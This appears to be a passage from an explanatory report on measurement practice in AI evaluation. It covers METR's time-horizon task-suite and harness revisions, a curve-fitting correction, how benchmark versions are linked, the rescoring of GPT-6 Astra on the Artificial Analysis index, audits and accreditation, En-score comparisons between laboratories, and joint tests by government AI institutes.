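METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed a substantially different scaffold, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on two models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, before they were withdrawn, although it had to use the old harness. Evaluators who know that a provider is about to withdraw a model can also run new tasks on it while it is still available.

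METR points out that 131 days lies within TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but it is only just inside. METR acknowledges that this interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, 53 of them revised, so one would expect their results to differ by less than the interval allows.

### Running the old and new harness side by side

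In the same release, METR replaced Vivaria, the harness it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. To measure the effect of the change, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both harnesses. Using an old and a new instrument on the same objects is called parallel running.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
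| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR also compared each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. The difference for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant, although its horizon was 34% longer with Inspect. A few long tasks can shift a horizon considerably, whereas the task-by-task comparison is a test for a consistent difference across all tasks. METR concludes that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

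Because the models and tasks were the same, these comparisons separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the new tasks. METR also ran three models on the new suite with both harnesses, which gives four results for o3:

| Tasks | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New suite | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing only the harness, from Vivaria to Inspect, lowers o3's horizon by 17% on the old task suite but raises it by 3% on the new one. Changing only the task suite raises it by 23% with Vivaria and by 53% with Inspect. The harness may matter more for some tasks than for others, or the results may have varied from run to run. These four numbers aren't enough to tell which, but repeated runs of each combination of harness and suite could be.

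Parallel running also can't show which harness is right, because there is no reference value for o3's horizon. It can't show which part of the harness caused a difference unless the evaluator changes one part at a time. And it is little help in estimating the change for models that nobody ran on both harnesses. The five changes average −4%, but individual models changed by as much as 35% in either direction, so correcting a sixth model by 4% would make little sense.

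The two sets of runs should also happen at about the same time. If an evaluator compares new runs with stored runs from six months earlier, any change the provider made to the model in between will look like an effect of the harness.

### An extra term in METR's analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the code that fits its curve of success rate against task length. The curve has two unknowns for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. METR meant to choose the values that made the observed successes and failures most likely, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood. The code instead maximised

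C × log-likelihood − β²,

with C set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. Here it favoured small values of β, which made every curve too shallow.

As described earlier, a shallow curve raises the horizons of strong models. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the fitted curve gets down to 50% at

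4 × (0.7 / 0.3) = 9.3 hours.

With a slope of 0.9, the success rate reaches 50% at 4 × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/0.9) = 10.3 hours. A weak model that passes 30% of four-minute tasks reaches 50% on shorter tasks, so the same change in slope lowers its horizon from 1.7 to 1.6 minutes.

The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Aigazine had reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR's corrected estimate, just under 12 hours, is about 17% lower. The mistake had also made 80% horizons generally too short. METR fitted new curves to the stored results and did not have to run any model again. It left the penalty in the code but set C to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

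### How well METR reviewed its earlier results

Evaluators can carry out a look-back review of published scores after finding a fault in an instrument, as is done when a torque wrench fails its calibration. They identify the affected results, recalculate them, and check whether any conclusion or decision changes.

METR did the recalculation well. It compared the original and corrected horizons of all its models and explained why the error affected them differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, has a dated list of updates and links to the data and code, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The page also still has the TH1 results.

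METR followed up the consequences less thoroughly. In its entry for 3 March, it mentioned a regularisation mistake that affected measurements, but didn't give the size or direction of the effect. It gave both in the later post, but didn't say when the mistake entered the code. The text of the January announcement still gives 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of 131 days, with no correction notice.

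The doubling time probably changed little. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 7.6 times in 1,000 days. If the correction lowered the last model's horizon by 20% and left the first one's unchanged, the horizon would double about 7.3 times in that period, and the doubling time would be about 137 days. Adding a sentence about this to the correction would have saved forecasters the calculation.

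Decisions that depend on a single model's horizon are more sensitive to corrections. If a company had promised extra safeguards at 13 hours, the correction would have moved Opus 4.6 from above the limit to below it, whereas with a limit of 8 hours the model would have stayed above. A plant can look up each job in the wrench's usage record, but METR can't know everyone who has relied on a public score. It could still put a notice on each of its own pages that quotes an affected figure, and write to the companies it has evaluated.

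### Linking two versions

If a model is no longer available, an evaluator can't run it on the new version of an instrument. Linking estimates the missing score from tasks or models that the two versions share.

METR left 102 of its original tasks unchanged when it removed or revised others. An evaluator could use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every task separately for each version. Each version's scale would have an arbitrary zero, so the evaluator would use the shared tasks to align the two. If those tasks have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and 0.7 on the new one, the evaluator subtracts 0.5 from an ability estimate on the new scale to convert it to the old one.

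This assumes that the shared tasks have not become easier or harder relative to the others. Suppose their solutions have leaked, so that their average difficulty on the new scale appears to be 0.4. The evaluator will subtract only 0.2, so new models will appear better on the old scale than they are. A change of harness can cause a similar error if it affects the shared tasks differently from the rest.

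Common models provide another link. The seven models in the table of TH1 and TH1.1 values roughly follow the formula

TH1.1 = 0.35 × TH1^1.26,

with both horizons in minutes. The exponent matches the ratio of the two doubling times, 165/131, so the faster trend since 2023 amounts to a stretching of the scale. For o3, the formula converts 94 minutes to 107, and METR measured 121. For Opus 4.5, it gives about 440 minutes, but METR measured only 320.

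An error of that size matters near a threshold. Linking through common models also assumes that the formula holds for models not used to derive it. That would be a bold assumption for GPT-2, which is much weaker than any of the seven, or for any future model that is much stronger.

### GPT-6 Astra at 61 and at 53

In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. A few days later, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 53 on version 4.3.

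The two scores are two revisions apart. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test of office work and one on long documents, removed GPQA-Diamond, corrected some answer keys and changed the weights. Version 4.3 added harder command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and a test of business workflows (AutomationBench-AA). The four tests added in these revisions make up 40% of version 4.3.

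Four other models with scores on both versions can serve as a link:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |

The first four scores fell by 12.7 points on average. An equal drop would put Astra at 48.5, and a straight line fitted to the other four models' scores predicts almost the same, 48.2. Astra's actual score is more than 4 points higher. The new version is therefore harder for all five models, but the added difficulty is smaller for Astra. Four models from two companies are a small basis for comparing the two versions, but their drops differ by less than 2 points, so rounding alone can't explain Astra's higher score.

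The revisions widened Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 points on version 4.3. Much of the last increase probably comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%. Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points on that test, which adds 1.9 points to its overall lead. The workflow test adds about 0.4.

Each version gives the correct average for Astra on its own mix of tests. An outside index from Epoch AI also places Astra ahead of Sol. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores on that index of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. The index uses different units, so its scores don't show whether 0.3 or 6 points is the better estimate of Astra's lead.

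The change is hard to follow in the published record. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves an early account in which Astra performed similarly to Sol on the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 9 September, reports a gain of 6 points and doesn't mention the earlier score. Moving every model to the latest version keeps a leaderboard consistent, but readers who want to check OpenAI's 61.2 also need an archive of the old scores, like METR's for TH1.

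The timing of a change can also raise doubts, because an evaluator who already knows how a new model performs could choose tests and weights that favour it. Artificial Analysis said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, and that rapid progress then made an interim update necessary. There is no sign that it chose the new tests to favour Astra, and Fable 5.1 led version 4.2. Fixing the tests and weights before the launch would avoid the suspicion.

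### When a revised benchmark is a new one

A revised benchmark can reasonably continue the old series if a single conversion between old and new scores fits, within the scores' uncertainty, every model scored on both versions. If some models gain or lose much more than others, the two versions measure different things, and the evaluator should start a new series.

Version 4.1.1 of the index nearly passes this test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point and the rankings stayed largely the same, so the series could continue. The largest change was a rise of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2. Artificial Analysis was right to mention it separately, because it is larger than the gaps between many neighbouring models.

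Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 before version 4.3 and level with it afterward, so no single formula can convert the earlier scores to version 4.3 scores without erasing other differences between models.

TH1.1 is harder to judge. The formula linking it to TH1 is off by around 40% for some models, but the confidence intervals are so wide that this could be chance. The TH1 interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and almost any revision would pass a test that allows for so much uncertainty. A stricter test would compare the same models on the unchanged tasks, which removes the uncertainty from choosing different tasks. Until someone does that, it is safer not to mix TH1 and TH1.1 values in one trend, especially as METR believes the quantity has changed slightly.

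If every substantial revision started a new series, a field that changes this fast would have few long-term trends. An evaluator can instead link each version to the next, but the errors in the links accumulate. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of its index from January to November 2026, which makes eight links. If each link has an independent standard uncertainty of 1 point, the links alone add an uncertainty of √8 ≈ 2.8 points to a comparison between the first and last versions. The evaluator can avoid this by occasionally running the original version on a new model, while that version's tasks are still hard enough to separate the best models.

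## Audits, accreditation and comparison between laboratories

METR and Artificial Analysis corrected their own published scores. People who rely on a score may also want someone else to check the evaluator's work. Laboratories can arrange this in several ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | a systematic comparison of records and practice with stated requirements | an outsider checks whether a score follows from the stored logs |
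| Accreditation | official recognition that an organisation is competent to do named tasks | a national body approves a laboratory for one kind of model test |
| Certification | a written statement from an independent body that a product, person or management system meets a standard | a certifier confirms that a developer has procedures for managing AI risks |
| Proficiency testing | a comparison of a laboratory's result on a shared sample with a reference value or with other laboratories' results | five laboratories test the same model weights |

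According to KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*, assessors examine a testing laboratory's management system and technical competence before South Korea's scheme accredits it. Accreditation covers only certain fields, and sometimes only parts of a test. For example, IAS, a US accreditation body, accredited a laboratory in Korea for a standard on how plastics burn, except for one clause (IAS, 2025).

Accreditation bodies also check the certifiers. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A BSI certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not that any particular benchmark score is right.

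Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, organisers of proficiency tests follow ISO/IEC 17043, and certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. The source is *國際認證的(多邊)相互承認協議*, an overview of mutual recognition agreements by Taiwan's standards bureau (BSMI). Under one such agreement, 118 accreditation bodies in 119 economies recognise one another's approvals, which helps customers abroad trust a laboratory's report.

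### An audit that starts from one score

Suppose an evaluator has published a report that a model "resolves 80.0% of 484 coding items", with an uncertainty of 4 points. An auditor can ask for the record that supports each part of this claim. Laboratory assessors call this a vertical audit because it follows one result through every stage of the work.

| Part of the claim | Record | What the auditor does |
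|---|---|---|
| "a model" | configuration record | compares the model's dated name and settings with the stored requests |
| "484 coding items" | task files and their hash | recalculates the hash and looks for missing or repeated items |
| "resolves" | hidden tests, stored patches and results of the controls | grades the patches again and checks that reference solutions pass and empty attempts fail |
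| "80.0%" | list of all attempts | recounts the passes |
| "4 points" | uncertainty budget | asks for the evidence behind each component |
| the whole sentence | signed protocol, amendments and deviations | checks that the evaluator set the rules before seeing the results |

Suppose the recount confirms 387 passes, but the provider's usage record lists 497 attempts at 484 items. The protocol allows a second attempt only after an error message. Nine of the 13 extra attempts followed an error message, but the other four followed ordinary failures, and all of them passed. Without those four passes, the score is 383 out of 484, or 79.1%.

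That difference is well within the uncertainty, but the auditor should still report it, because the same engineer may have repeated failed items for other models. The evaluator then has to review those scores too. The auditor found the problem only because the provider kept a record that the evaluator couldn't edit.

Complete records of one run don't rule out selective reporting. The evaluator could have run the test three times and published the best score, so the auditor also needs a list of all runs, including abandoned ones. If a record is missing, the auditor has to avoid implying that the score is wrong. Without a record of the temperature setting, for instance, nobody can reproduce the run exactly, but the score may still be right.

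### The En score

In a proficiency test, an organiser compares laboratories' results instead of their records. A common measure is the En score:

En = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ is one laboratory's result, x₂ is the reference value or another laboratory's result, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. The result is satisfactory if En lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose one laboratory reports 62% for a model and another reports 70%, each with an expanded uncertainty of 5 points. Ignoring the sign,

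En = 8 / √(5² + 5²) = 8 / 7.07 = 1.13,

so the comparison fails. If the two laboratories had measured the same quantity and stated their uncertainties correctly, a gap of at least 8 points would occur only about 2% of the time. If the 70% is a well-established reference value, the first laboratory probably has a problem. If it is just another participant's result, either laboratory could be wrong, or both.

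A laboratory can improve its En score by reporting a larger uncertainty. If the first laboratory had reported an uncertainty of 7 points instead of 5, En would have been 0.93 and both would have passed. The organiser should therefore also set a maximum uncertainty, above which a result is too vague to be useful.

The calculation needs a further adjustment if both laboratories used the same items. Part of each laboratory's 5-point uncertainty reflects how the score might change with different items, and this part should be removed because it can't explain a gap between scores on the same items. If the choice of items contributes an uncertainty of 4 points, √(5² − 4²) = 3 points remain. A 5-point gap, such as 65% against 70%, would pass with the full uncertainties (En = 0.71) but fail with the reduced ones (En = 1.18).

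Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence that their results are correct if they share equipment. Two laboratories that use the same faulty harness may both be wrong and still get an En score near zero.

An organiser could run a proficiency test for AI evaluation laboratories by sending each one the same model weights, test items and protocol. To test only the grading, the organiser could send answers that experts have already judged. A hosted model is a poor sample because its provider may change it between one laboratory's run and the next.

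### Joint tests by government institutes

The first joint test by the International Network came close to a proficiency test. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. The table gives two results from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer.

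| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

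Singapore AISI describes the updated results as aligned, but by the En score they are borderline. It doesn't define the ± figures, which match one standard error for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 1.2 and 1.0 points, so for the UK and the US

En = 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02.

The remaining gap is about 21 questions. If the institutes used the same questions, the gap probably comes from differences in their set-ups. For instance, the US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples, while the UK apparently used different ones.

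On SQuAD2.0, the UK and US results have an En score of 9.4, although neither institute made a mistake; they deliberately prompted the model in different ways to see how much this mattered. The UK gave basic instructions, while the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples. The three scores describe the same model under different amounts of elicitation, so the En score can't be used here to judge the laboratories.

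The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise dealt with agents, and its organisers wanted to learn about methods rather than rank models or laboratories.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a cybersecurity part in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. All three started with the same temperature, tools, token limit and ten attempts per task, and then each varied different settings. Success depended most on the benchmark. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, but the exercise covered only two models and few variations,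 so it could have missed a real effect.

Doubling the token limit on Cybench from 2.5 to 5 million tokens led to hardly any more successes, even though Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Someone who had only the logs could easily have mistakenly blamed the limit for those failures.

Faults in the test environment are a more serious concern. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models ran into such faults in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the success rates may be too low. The exercise used CAISI's implementation of Cybench, so a fault in that code could have affected every participant in the same way, and comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

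The two accounts of the exercise also disagree about which model did worse at higher temperatures. Seah and colleagues found that the success rate fell for Model E but not for Model F, whereas UK AISI attributes the decline to Model F. One of them has probably swapped the labels, and an auditor with the item-level results could quickly find out which.

Another part of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Singapore ran the tests, and people in the participating countries labelled the results. Two language models used as graders disagreed with the human labels in about 23% and 28% of cases. The human labellers could see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement. Some labels also depended on first deciding what agents are allowed to do, such as whether they may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing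 the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling these cases before the test, because otherwise two laboratories can score identical transcripts differently.

### NIST's blind test data

In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), one laboratory tests many models on data that the models' developers can't see. NIST announced the programme on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

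Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's score with its uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos.

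Blind data greatly reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. OpenAI could find the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public. Only NIST and the data provider can find such faults in blind data, unless NIST lets an independent auditor read the items in confidence or publishes them after it retires them.

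NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and it doesn't endorse the products it tests. A second laboratory could help reveal faults in NIST's own software. If that software cut off long answers, for example, it would do so for every model, and the leaderboard would still look consistent.

### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but binds the companies that sign it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A comparison between laboratories mainly provides evidence of reproducibility. To show external validity, a developer needs evidence from real use, such as the reviews METR obtained from project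 maintainers.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety policy could approve a decision based on a score from a faulty test. A registry of auditors, such as California's, makes them easier to identify, but registration is evidence of competence only if someone tests the auditors first.

*Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, applies existing software testing standards to AI. Testers who follow it identify an AI system's risks and choose tests based on them. It covers tests of the data as well as the model. Its definition of "ground truth", the label attached to a test item, comes with a note that the label may not match the real world, so an auditor can reasonably ask how an evaluator checked the labels.

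Other parts cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and text-generating models that respond to prompts. The last of these, part 8, is the most relevant to language models. According to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that is helping to write it, part 8 was still in preparation in late 2025 and deals with what makes a benchmark useful. MLCommons has a stake in that question because it publishes its own benchmarks, which parts 2 and 3 cite as examples.

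At least one laboratory is accredited for a kind of AI testing by KOLAS, which accredits testing laboratories under the Korean version of ISO/IEC 17025. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that this institute has added ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring machine-learning performance, to its accredited scope. The tests concern classification, such as sorting photographs of parts into sound and defective. Each item has one correct label, and the score is simple arithmetic. Accreditation for this work does not show that a laboratory can run a coding agent in a sandbox or judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous.

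### Whether accreditation makes results trustworthy

Accreditation is meant to let customers trust what a laboratory reports. The reasoning is that accreditation shows the laboratory is competent, that a competent laboratory produces valid results, and that independent auditors confirm it continues to work properly.

The first premise is the strongest, if it refers only to the accredited tests. Assessors examine the staff's technical ability as well as the paperwork, and proficiency tests show whether the laboratory gets the right answer on a sample it hasn't seen.

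A laboratory can run a test correctly and still get wrong results if the test itself is faulty. For example, a laboratory that ran SWE-bench Verified without error would still reject valid solutions to the pylint task. Ten such laboratories would agree closely with one another, so their En scores would not reveal the fault.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate the methods they develop themselves, and standard methods that they modify or use outside their intended scope. Accreditation is therefore evidence that a laboratory's own tests are valid. But a laboratory that uses a published standard method as intended only has to verify that it can carry the method out properly. If a popular benchmark became a standard method, its validity would depend mainly on the people who wrote and maintained it. Customers would then need evidence about the benchmark as well as the laboratory's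 certificate.

Another objection is that AI tests go out of date faster than accreditation bodies can review them. IAS (2026) accredits certifiers of management systems on a four-year cycle, with periodic assessments in between, while OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted about five months. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory, concedes that scientific rigour can make it hard to keep up with AI.

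Accreditation bodies can grant a laboratory a flexible scope, which covers a type of test and the laboratory's way of validating new methods. The laboratory can then add a method without waiting for the next assessment. For AI, this would be more practical than accrediting a laboratory for one version of one benchmark. The skills that assessors check, such as keeping complete logs and estimating uncertainty, also go out of date more slowly than the tasks. However, a laboratory may use a new method before any outside assessor has examined it, so customers should ask to see the laboratory's validation.

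The weakest premise behind audits is that auditors are independent. A company often chooses and pays its own auditor, who may lose the next contract after reporting an embarrassing fault. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to identify and reduce risks to their impartiality, and an accreditation body can withdraw its approval from those that don't. But an accredited laboratory can still belong to a company with an interest in the results. For example, ANAB (2025), a US accreditation body, expanded the accreditation of an AI inspection laboratory run by NVIDIA, which also develops AI systems. That accreditation covers inspection under ISO/IEC 17020, not testing under ISO/IEC 17025. The example shows that accreditation doesn't guarantee independence, not that the laboratory's inspections are biased.

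Publicly funded laboratories could avoid some of these conflicts. NPL argues that national metrology institutes can work with competing companies without self-interest affecting the results. But it also says that the institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies, and that continuous checks on AI systems are probably outside their role.

Changing who selects and pays the auditor would be a more direct remedy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and have a second laboratory repeat a random sample of evaluations. If the first laboratory inflates one score in five, a sample of ten evaluations has an 89% chance of including at least one inflated score.

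The second laboratory would notice the inflation only if it were large enough. If the true result is 62% and the first laboratory reports 70%, with an uncertainty of 5 points for each laboratory, the En score is 1.13 and the comparison fails. If the first laboratory reports 65%, the En score is 0.42 and the comparison passes. To detect such small inflation, the public body would have to compare many pairs of results and check whether the first laboratory's scores were higher on average.
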